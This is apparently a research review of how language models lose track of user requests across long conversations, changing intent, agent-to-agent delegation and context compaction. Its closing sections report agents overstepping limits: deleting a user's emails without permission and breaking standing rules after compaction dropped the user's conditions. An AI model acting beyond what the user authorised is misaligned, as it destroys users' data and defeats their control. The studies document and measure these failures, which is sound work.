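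Patching should make answers longer. Laban and colleagues found that by the end of a sharded conversation, attempts on four of the tasks were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same request in one message. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer. These results are consistent with patching, but programs can be long for other reasons.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this cause more directly. They took finished sharded conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models and almost 3,000 conversations, the new answers scored an average of 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, as expected if the earlier replies were doing harm.

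The gain came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening the text. Li and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of 264 conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short replacement.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64% of these, replacing at least one of the replies improved the result. This figure is probably too high as a measure of harm, because they picked conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have come out better by chance.

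Earlier replies therefore do some damage, but the average gain of 2.7 points from deleting them is small compared with the losses in the original experiment. That gain may understate the harm, because deleting every reply also removes useful work, such as a correct first half of a program. Even without its earlier replies, a model can still fail to combine what the user has said.

**Models neglect the middle of the conversation.** This was seen in the summarising task, where documents arrive in batches and the model has to cite them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. Better models showed less of this. The finding comes from only one task, which has far more text than the others, so it is weak evidence on whether a model would overlook a single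 sentence. Still, an agent may give too little weight to a condition that the user mentions soon after the opening request.

**Long replies bring in extra assumptions.** Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs of each model on each instruction by reply length. The runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and those with the longest averaged 35.6. The difference was largest for Python functions, where the shortest replies scored 55 and the longest 43. For calls to other software, the longest replies scored higher, at 51 against 42. The comparison is between runs of the same model on the same problem, so the difference isn't just due to hard problems needing long answers. But a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, so the longer replies could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The five-point difference is again only a small part of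 the overall loss.

### Is the test fair to the models?

The scoring does not penalize a model for answering early, which may often be what the user wants. Someone who asks for a restaurant, for example, may well prefer a first suggestion to a series of questions. Each conversation gets credit for its best attempt, so wrong guesses along the way don't lower the score. Low scores come from failing to answer correctly even after the last shard has arrived.

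A related complaint is that the models had no reason to expect more details. Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained almost seven points on Python functions but lost six on calls to other software.

A bigger problem is that the simulated user rarely corrects anything. A person who reads "three hours, assuming none of them melt" would probably reply that some of them do melt and that the answer is wrong. The simulated user might mention the melting but would seldom say that the answer is wrong. The researchers saw a few replies like "No, I want it sorted differently", but they hadn't asked the simulator for them. Without such corrections, the model has to infer that the new fact makes its old answer wrong.

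Explicit correction would probably help, but not enough to remove the problem. In one variant, the last user message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restated every shard. GPT-4o still scored much lower than when it received the same shards in a single message.

Laban and colleagues accept that their conversations are artificial, but argue that these are easier for models than real ones. The simulated user states the goal in the first message, always has a solvable problem, reveals everything by the end, and never gets confused or gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore think the experiment probably understates how often models get lost.

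This is plausible for users who forget a condition or change their minds, which Tack and colleagues went on to test. It is less convincing for a user who reads each answer and objects to mistakes, since the simulated user doesn't give the model that help. The experiment also covered only English tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out work like drafting a speech, where users and models often go through several versions on purpose.

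### Reruns on newer models

The loss has shrunk since 2025 but is still substantial. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban and his team repeated the experiment on newer models and found an average loss of 33% on the original six tasks. The models improved most on Python, where some lost only 10% to 20%. Provenance Brief's digest of the article, published under the same title, dates it to 28 February 2026 and lists GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models.

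The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The old 39% is the loss on sharded requests relative to full ones, whereas The Decoder describes the new figure as the loss relative to concatenated requests. The 15 original models lost about 36% relative to concatenated requests, so on that basis the loss has fallen by three percentage points rather than six.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (October 2025), by a separate group, had already reported losses of this size in the older models. The paper is mainly about a training method, but it also tests existing models on four of the tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of their concatenated performance.

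The September 2026 study by Li and colleagues tested three older models and two recent ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the original benchmark. In about a third of the cases (977 of 2,989), a model solved the problem with the full instruction but failed in the sharded conversation, or lost at least 10 points on a task with graded scores. Every model had such cases on every task. The net loss is smaller, because that proportion doesn't subtract the cases in which a model did better in conversation. The loss varied by model and task, and the models that did best on full instructions did not always lose the least in conversation.

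Scores fall less in question answering when the question is revealed piece by piece. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, split 750 questions that require several facts into pieces and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. One piece described a programme as the creation of "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", a cartoon character, so the model had to identify the actor before the programme. When the models answered from memory, their scores fell by 17%.

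Handa and Azad also let the models search a collection of documents before each reply, as many commercial assistants do. The loss was then 11.7% if the search used everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% if it used only the latest message, which may never produce a search for the combination of facts the user cares about. Unreliability rose by 47%, while the best runs stayed fairly stable, a milder version of the 2025 pattern. The loss may be smaller because the models are newer, but the task is probably the bigger reason. A short factual answer leaves little to revise, and Laban and colleagues had predicted the largest losses on tasks that involve writing and revising something.

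The effect also appears in speech systems, although the ones with published results are no longer new. In *SCB* (2026), a spoken version of the test, four commercial systems from OpenAI and Google all scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower when the pieces came one at a time than when they came together. GPT-4o Realtime, which lost the least, scored 70.0% on the original wording, 81.6% on the concatenated pieces and 76.6% in conversation. Rewording a problem as a list of simple statements can evidently make it easier to follow by ear. Comparing the conversation score with the original wording alone would therefore have shown a gain and missed the drop from spreading the statements over several turns.

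## Simulated conversations in which the user's intent changes

In Laban and colleagues' conversations, everything the user says stays true, so a model can succeed by combining it all. This stops working when users change their minds. In the restaurant conversation, "make it Brooklyn" replaces part of the earlier request, while "I am vegan" still holds. The model has to discard some information as well as gather it, and users seldom say which earlier statements still apply.

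Models often fail to discard outdated information, even in trivial tasks. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), a model reads a list in which the same items repeatedly get new values, then has to give the latest value. The right answer appears just before the question, but according to a summary in *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy falls towards zero by a similar amount each time the number of outdated values doubles. The models mostly answer with older values of the same item, and telling them to ignore those values barely helps. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models, and in all of them old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable memory tests. A list of values is much simpler than a conversation, but a user who revises a request several times creates a similar list.

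### Three kinds of change

Tack and colleagues describe the user's intent at turn t as

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Kₜ, yₜ)

Here f is the task, C is the set of conditions with their current values, K is the part of C that the user has already told the model, and y is the right answer. The intent can change between turns in three ways.

| Change | In symbols | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, Kₜ₋₁ ⊆ Kₜ | The intent stays the same and the model learns more of it | "I am vegan" |
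| Revise | fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Cₜ ≠ Cₜ₋₁, Kₜ keeps its size | The user gives a new value for a condition they had already stated | "Make it Brooklyn" |
| Switch | fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁, Cₜ and Cₜ₋₁ overlap | The user moves to a related task, and shared conditions carry over | "Book it for four" |

The last message also reveals the size of the party. The definitions allow such mixtures, but each turn in the experiments has only one kind of change.

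### Building a conversation backwards

If a simulated user changes their mind freely, there is no reference answer for their final request. Tack and colleagues therefore make the final request in every conversation a benchmark problem with a known answer, and construct the earlier turns to lead up to it.

To create a revision, GPT 5.1 generates a wrong value, which the user states early on and later corrects. In the snowball problem, the user might first say that Jay makes 30 snowballs an hour, then correct this to 20. To create a switch, GPT 5.1 generates an earlier task that shares some of the conditions, such as working out how many snowballs melt in an hour. Reveals require no new content because the user can hold back an existing condition for a few turns.

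A script then spreads these changes over the conversation. The user always states a wrong value before correcting it, and finishes describing one task before moving to the next. Each message starts with a stock phrase, such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and then gives only the new information. GPT 5.1 also checks the invented material, rejecting any wrong value that alters more than one detail and any earlier task whose extra conditions would change the final answer.

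This method could overstate how well the models follow changes in the user's intent. Every conversation ends with the published version of a problem, so a model trained on that problem might restore the right value without following what the user said.

### Nine models on four kinds of task

In the main test, the user makes each kind of change twice over seven turns. The tasks come from GSM8K (200 school arithmetic problems), BIRD-SQL (100 database queries), BrowseComp+ (100 search questions that combine several clues) and SWE-Bench Verified (50 bugs in real software). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single complete message, followed by the percentage solved after a conversation in which the user's intent changes.

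| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
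| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The arithmetic result is the most reliable. The problems are meant for schoolchildren, and all nine models solve nearly all of them when each is given in a single message. When the user's intent changes during the conversation, every model loses between 16 and 22 points. GPT 5.5, for example, drops from 198 correct answers to 161.

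The software column is much weaker evidence. It covers only 50 tasks, so chance alone can move a score near 80% by about 11 percentage points either way. GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one task and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

Tack and colleagues attribute the three zeros largely to agents such as GPT 5.1 using up their 100 tool calls per turn or running out of time. Fewer than four calls in 100 ran or applied any code, and the rest searched or read files. The user of such an agent still gets nothing, but the zero doesn't show whether the agent understood the request. The column also doesn't compare all nine models on equal terms, because Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 hit the limit so readily that the researchers allowed them 200 calls per turn.

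### Which change does the most damage

Tack and colleagues also ran GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 on conversations with only some of the changes. These are the scores for GPT 5.5.

| Changes in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
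| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

They conclude that switching tasks is consistently the hardest change. This is clearly right for arithmetic and database queries, and GPT 5.1 shows the same pattern (98% to 87%, and 72% to 59%). But in search, GPT 5.5 lost three points with two switches and 19 with two reveals, perhaps because an agent that starts with half the clues searches for a long time in the wrong direction.

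More changes don't always lower scores. On database queries, GPT 5.5 scores higher with all three kinds of change than with switches alone, and on software repairs it scores higher with two revisions than with none. The samples are small, so these increases are probably noise, which is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points elsewhere in the table.

The message that causes a switch can be very short. In one database conversation the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The model has to use earlier turns to work out that "them" refers to female customers born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. Models also did worse when a reveal or revision followed the switch than when the switch came last, so the difficulty may lie in combining the earlier information that still applies with the information that follows the switch.

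The researchers stopped GPT 5.1 after each turn of the arithmetic conversations and asked it to state what the user currently wanted, so that they could separate misreading the request from failing at the work. A second model judged the answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches (89% with one). Its final answers were correct in 97%, 96.5% and 87% of cases, respectively. Both sets of figures fall in the same order, which suggests that the model's errors come from losing track of the request rather than from the arithmetic. With two switches, however, GPT 5.1 solved the problem more often than it described the request correctly, so either the judge was strict or some of the misreadings were harmless.

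Letting GPT 5.1 reason before replying made almost no difference in arithmetic conversations where the user's intent changed. It scored 82% with reasoning and 83% without. Changes of intent lowered scores more on harder tasks. When the researchers removed a hint that explained specialist terms in the database questions, GPT 5.5's score fell by 3.6% with a single message and by 9% in the conversation with changing intent. Restating the user's current intent at every turn recovered part of the loss.

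### Wishes the user has withdrawn

Tack and colleagues' three kinds of change leave out a common one, in which the user drops a condition. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include it in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They study what they call intent drift, where parts of the request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, IntentFlux, treats the intent as a set of separate goals, G. A user can add a goal (G ∪ {g}), delete one (G ∖ {g}) or replace one with another. Like Tack and colleagues, they start from a solved task, so they know the final set and can use the original scorer. They then add two kinds of information that later become outdated. A *variant* is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is a plausible condition that the user later withdraws. They keep a decoy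 only if following it would change the score, so a model that ignores the withdrawal can't get full credit. The conversation ends with a neutral request for the answer that doesn't summarize what the user now wants.

They first ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average number of variants rose from 0.95 to 2.24, and the average number of decoys rose from 0.61 to 2.50. The average score fell 19%, from 0.476 to 0.384. That average combines pass-or-fail scores with partial marks for captions and summaries, and the change varied widely by type of task. Scores on one set of programming problems fell from 0.582 to 0.273, while scores on calls to other software rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705. The conversations also grew from 13 turns to 37, so this test can't separate the effect of outdated information from the effect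 of length.

Next, they gave eight models the same 125 tasks, once with the final request in a single message and once at each level of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of tasks that earned full marks.

| Model | One message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 | 34 | 24 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58 | 37 | 38 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 38 | 32 | 26 |
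| GLM 5.2 | 58 | 37 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 38 | 26 | 22 |
| HY3 | 59 | 33 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64 | 45 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59 | 29 | 24 | 23 |

The scores in the first column look low because 42 of the 125 tasks are captions and summaries, where full marks are almost unattainable. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on any of those tasks, under any condition. Of the other 83, it got 79 correct with one message and 33 at the hardest level.

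To test whether conversation length caused the lower scores, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the whole request at the start, then sent as many messages as in the changing conversations, all confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the changing conversations. On arithmetic, however, the model solved 20 of 21 problems from a single message but only 14 in the long conversation without changes, the same number as when the user changed their mind. Tack and colleagues found no such harm when their user only repeated earlier messages to GPT 5.1, and 21 problems are too few to establish whether length alone harms performance on arithmetic.

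The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Qwen3.5-122B scores lower in two other tests. In the eight-model comparison, its average score in changing conversations on the same 125 tasks is between 0.23 and 0.29. In a later test of StateForge, a tool that keeps a running record of the user's current goals, it scores 0.367 without the tool. Even the highest of the three figures, 0.469, is far below 0.778.

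Zhang and colleagues ran one test in which the agent takes actions, using simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user's wishes changed, but it fully completed 19% of the tasks whether or not they changed. The score did not fall when the simulated user happened to restate the whole request at the end, so a benchmark whose simulated user did this would have missed the problem.

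### What each study isolates

In both studies, when the user changes their request partway through a conversation, models often fail tasks they could do from a single message. The extra turns explain little of this in either study, at least outside arithmetic. Tack and colleagues vary the kind of change, so they can compare a revision with a switch. Zhang and colleagues vary the amount of outdated information and make sure that acting on it lowers the score.

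Neither design proves that an outdated goal caused a particular failure. When Zhang and colleagues read through failed conversations, they found that agents had often correctly left out the deleted goal but made a different mistake. In calls to other software, a common mistake was to notice the change but put the new value in the wrong slot, as if someone heard "make it four people, not two" and booked a table for two at four o'clock.

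### Proposals that the user rejects

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the outdated wish. In one of its 414 tasks, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. In two versions of the task, the user asks partway through whether two bags would make sense. The user accepts the change in one version, so the answer becomes $150, and rejects it in the other, so the answer stays at $300. In a third version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags but doesn't propose a change.

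The study also covers newer models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four kinds of task (arithmetic, programming, database queries and calls to other software).

| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Piece by piece | 63 | 61 | 55 |
| With two neutral questions | 61 | 54 | 51 |
| With an accepted change | 60 | 62 | 50 |
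| With a rejected change | 54 | 58 | 47 |

A rejected proposal lowers scores more on average than an accepted one, even though it doesn't change the user's intent. Neutral questions, which discuss the condition without proposing a change, already lower scores by about four points, so only the remaining three or four come from the rejection itself. Claude Sonnet 5 performs well after accepted changes and worst after neutral questions, mainly because its programming score drops from 88% to 58%.

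Revealing the request in pieces causes most of the loss, though it barely hurt the GPT models in Tack and colleagues' arithmetic test. Chen and colleagues' conversations usually have more pieces, which may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues' procedure may also lower scores. On database queries revealed piece by piece, seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43%, although they range from a small open model to Claude Sonnet 5. The differences between the versions are therefore more informative than the scores.

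Chen and colleagues also looked at tasks that a model solved in the piece-by-piece version but failed after a change. The wrong replies contained the rejected value 60% of the time when the user had rejected the change, and the old value 31% of the time when the user had accepted it. In one arithmetic problem, the user suggested paying a worker $0.90 per task instead of $0.80, then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna calculated with $0.90 anyway. The percentages somewhat overstate the problem, since a reply counts even if it mentions the rejected or old value only in an explanation.

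Mentioning an abandoned idea can itself be a fault, for instance in a text the user wants to send to someone. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests to revise a text, 20% of replies that adopted the user's new framing still revealed the old one.

Accuracy falls further as the user keeps hesitating. In four of the models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of neutral questions. A rejected proposal lowered the eight models' accuracy from 92% to 84% even when the user wrote everything in one message. The models had no earlier replies of their own to build on in that case, so building on earlier replies can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

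### Agents that read the whole history before they start

Coding agents seem to handle a user's changes of mind better if they start work only after those changes are finished. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote several conversation histories for each of five software tasks, all ending in the same requirements. Some histories replaced or cancelled an earlier request, and others repeated the requirements or split them over several messages. The agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the plain request and 78.7% on average with the other histories.

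Wu and colleagues, however, stress that in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the plain request, it failed on at least one of the four equivalent histories. Agents vary from run to run, though, and an agent that fails a tenth of its runs at random would fail at least one of four about 34% of the time. Agents also failed more often after simple repetition (19 cases) than after an explicit replacement (8). The result is therefore weak evidence about changes of mind in particular. The steady average suggests that much of the damage in conversations comes from work the model has already done when the user's intent changes, although five tasks are too few to establish this.

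In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents about 60% of the way through 165 tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, met the final request in roughly half the cases after an addition or a correction, and agents made most of their progress within ten actions of the interruption. The study compared them with agents that never received the update, rather than agents that had the final request from the start, so it doesn't measure how much the late change reduced their success.

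Follow-up requests are also harder than opening ones. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues with an incomplete first request and two follow-ups that depend on it. Every model did worse on the follow-ups. The best agent handled 69.6% of individual requests and 39.8% of whole dialogues. If its failures were independent from one request to the next, it would complete about 34% of dialogues, so some dialogues are evidently harder than others.

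The newest models have had less testing of this kind. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on repairing 72 software faults with a simulated user who is sometimes vague or blames the wrong cause. GPT-6 Astra had repaired 12.5% of the faults after one turn and 82% by the eighth, while Claude Fable 5.1 went from 32% to 76%. The user mostly clarifies the request and doesn't change it, so these results measure how well the models recover from a poor description, which is easier than adapting to a change of mind. On the 50 tasks with a single fault, GPT-6 Astra still did worse with this user than with one who was always clear and correct, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.66 on a scale that rewards early repairs.

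## Experiments on long tasks and on agents that pass work to other agents

In the conversations described so far, models had to piece together what the user wanted from scattered or outdated messages. Even when a user states a request completely, the agent may do the work badly or pass an altered version of it to another agent, or its software may drop part of the request when it shortens the conversation.

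### Measuring damage with edits that cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests models by asking for an edit and then for its reverse. For example, a model is asked to split an accountant's ledger into one file per expense category, and then to merge the files back into one, in order of date. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so the result can be checked automatically against the original. Otherwise, someone would normally have to prepare a correct version of every edited document.

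Each instruction is complete and starts a new session, so the model can't copy the original from an earlier message. Ten of these round trips in a row make up a workflow of 20 requests.

The test covers 52 fields, including programming, accounting, recipes and sheet music, and uses real documents. For each field, the researchers wrote software that extracts a document's content and scores its similarity to the original from 0 to 100. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't change the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. The score reflects how much the errors matter, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the text is wrong.

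All 19 models damaged the documents. The table gives the scores for seven of them, including the best and the worst.

| Model | After 2 requests | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

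The average final score was about 50. Python programs were the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in only 11 of the 52 fields. Short tests can also mislead, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two requests but were 16 points apart after 20.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro made an error of this size in 38% of its runs and GPT 5.4 in 55%. A user could therefore check the first few edits, find nothing wrong, and stop checking before a large error occurs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced mistakes, which are probably harder to notice.

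The damage adds up more slowly than the early results suggest. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of its score in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. This is consistent with errors clustering in the harder documents, as misreadings cluster in some conversations.

### What made the damage worse

GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents ten times as long. Removing related but unnecessary files from the context raised its score by 0.4 points after two requests and by more than six after 20. Extending the workflow to 100 requests lowered its score to 59. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes.

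Four GPT models ended with scores about six points lower on average when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for running code and handling files. A program can change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but the models often rewrote files by hand instead. GPT 4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%.

The instructions left nothing out, so the experiment mostly measures how well models do the work, not how well they understand what the user wants. A judge model reviewed 12,409 of the edits and found that the models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 94% of them, so low scores came mainly from mistakes in the work. In 17% they had attempted only part of it, which may make the scores slightly too high because a partial edit is easier to reverse. The method also can't show which of two opposite edits caused the damage, or whether the first edit was any good.

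Nobody looks at the document between requests during the test, so it is harsher than much real work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test and points out that commercial products can add checks and specialised tools that the study's simple agent lacked. The scores are also probably out of date. Final scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, and developers have since released stronger models than any in the study.

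### When one agent briefs another

Some products divide a job among several agents. An *orchestrator* reads the user's request, splits it into parts and writes a message about each part to an *executor*, a second model that does the work and reports back. The executor often starts with an empty context, in which case the orchestrator's message is its only information about what the user wants.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested this arrangement on factual questions, such as the release years of five books. Some questions were about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. The executors could search the web, but the orchestrator couldn't. For comparison, a single agent answered the same questions using its own searches. The researchers tested four models, always using the same model for both roles.

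To find details that the user never gave, the researchers showed GPT-5.6 Luna the user's question and the orchestrator's first message about each book. They asked it to copy out any words that narrowed or changed which work was meant, such as a type of work, a person or a date. They also told it to ignore whether the detail was true, so "novel" counted as an addition even when the work was a novel. The researchers then calculated how many of the added types and authors were correct.

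For books from 2014 to 2019, additions were common and usually right. When GPT-5 had to delegate every question, 93% of the types and 95% of the authors it added were correct. For books published in 2026, 6% of the types and none of the authors were correct. Across the four models and both ways of delegating, between 47% and 100% of the types added for new books were wrong. These percentages are shares of the additions, not of all messages, and GPT-5 named authors much less often for new books.

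One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The mistake went like this:

1. The user lists several titles, including this one, and asks for the release year of each.
2. GPT-5 assumes that the title refers to a song by the band Lord Huron and asks the executor when the song came out.
3. The executor answers 2015, which is correct for the song.
4. The user, who wanted the year of the novel, gets an answer that is 11 years out.

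The executor could not notice the problem because it never saw the user's list. The requests in this test also contributed, because they asked for the release year of "each of the following" without saying that the titles were books. A single agent can make the same guess, and 37% of the types GPT-5 added to its own searches for new books were wrong. But a single agent still has the whole list when a novel turns up in the results.

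An executor can also follow a wrong brief despite what it finds. GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked for the year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually another 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted this. Banning orchestrators from adding details to briefs would also block helpful additions. In another case, the orchestrator correctly named the author of a book called *Sebring*, which helped the executor find it.

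On the new books, GPT-5 answered 91% of questions correctly as a single agent, 60% when it had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. Averaged over all models and topics, accuracy on recent facts was 75% for single agents, 66% when delegation was required and 64% when it was optional. On older facts, accuracy was nearly the same in all three setups.

Invented details explain only part of this gap. Executors also often didn't mention that a website had failed to load, so the orchestrator didn't know to try another source. When GPT-5 had to delegate, telling executors to report such failures raised its score on recent economic growth figures from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored alone. The samples were small, with only 100 new books, and Stojanovska and colleagues tested older models.

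A wrong release year does little harm, but an orchestrator could distort an authorisation in the same way. Suppose a user wants to approve the restaurant before the agent books it. If the orchestrator writes only "book a vegan place in Brooklyn for four", the executor can follow that instruction exactly and still book a restaurant the user hasn't approved.

### How compaction works

An agent can also lose a condition without passing the work to another agent. Most coding agents rely on compaction during long tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the context is about 90% to 95% full, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far. It then discards the old messages and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue.

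The summary is meant to keep the work going, so it mainly covers the goal, the progress so far and the next step. A condition such as "ask me first" fits none of these, and if the summary omits it, the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examined live sessions of Claude Code and found that, after automatic compaction, the summary takes the place of the user's latest message and includes an instruction to continue "without asking the user any further questions". An agent that should have asked first may then have only an instruction not to ask.

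### Testing whether "ask me first" survives

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, modelled on a reported case of an agent deleting a user's emails. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. A scripted user asked it to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

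Over 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary dropped the user's condition in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the condition (8%).

The second comparison is more informative than the first, because the agent received the message "continue" only after compaction and might have taken it as permission even with the full conversation in view. Repeating the condition in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason some deletions remained is that a summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

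Wang and colleagues then tested 15 conditions in much more varied material, including chats, tool use and web research. The summarising methods kept 17% of the conditions on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Conditions about how to do the work survived least often. More conditions survived in shorter conversations, with about 90% kept in agent conversations of 10,000 tokens. Calling the condition important raised survival from 24% to 38% with one summarising prompt.

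The 17% probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary conversations. To make each chat long enough, the researchers joined an average of 128 separate chats, and they usually put the condition in the first message, so a summariser might reasonably treat it as belonging to an old topic. However, they also tested 126 conditions that people had written for real programming tasks, and no method kept more than 29% of those.

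### Does the missing condition cause the violation?

In the inbox test, summaries that lost the condition may also have differed in other ways. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the cause more carefully. An agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and works on other things until its context is compacted. The user then asks for something the rule forbids. None of the seven models broke a rule while it was still in context, but after compaction they broke one in 30% of sessions.

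With one of the models, GLM-5.1, Chen varied only whether the summary included the rule. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back. Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and in 53% with those of a DeepSeek model, so an agent that usually follows the rules can still break them because of a poor summary.

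The 30% depends heavily on how short the summaries are. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Where the rule appears also matters. Compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, because the software did not compact that message. When the same rule came from the user, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points.

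Stronger models also lose conditions. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two, because each summary builds on the one before. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist.

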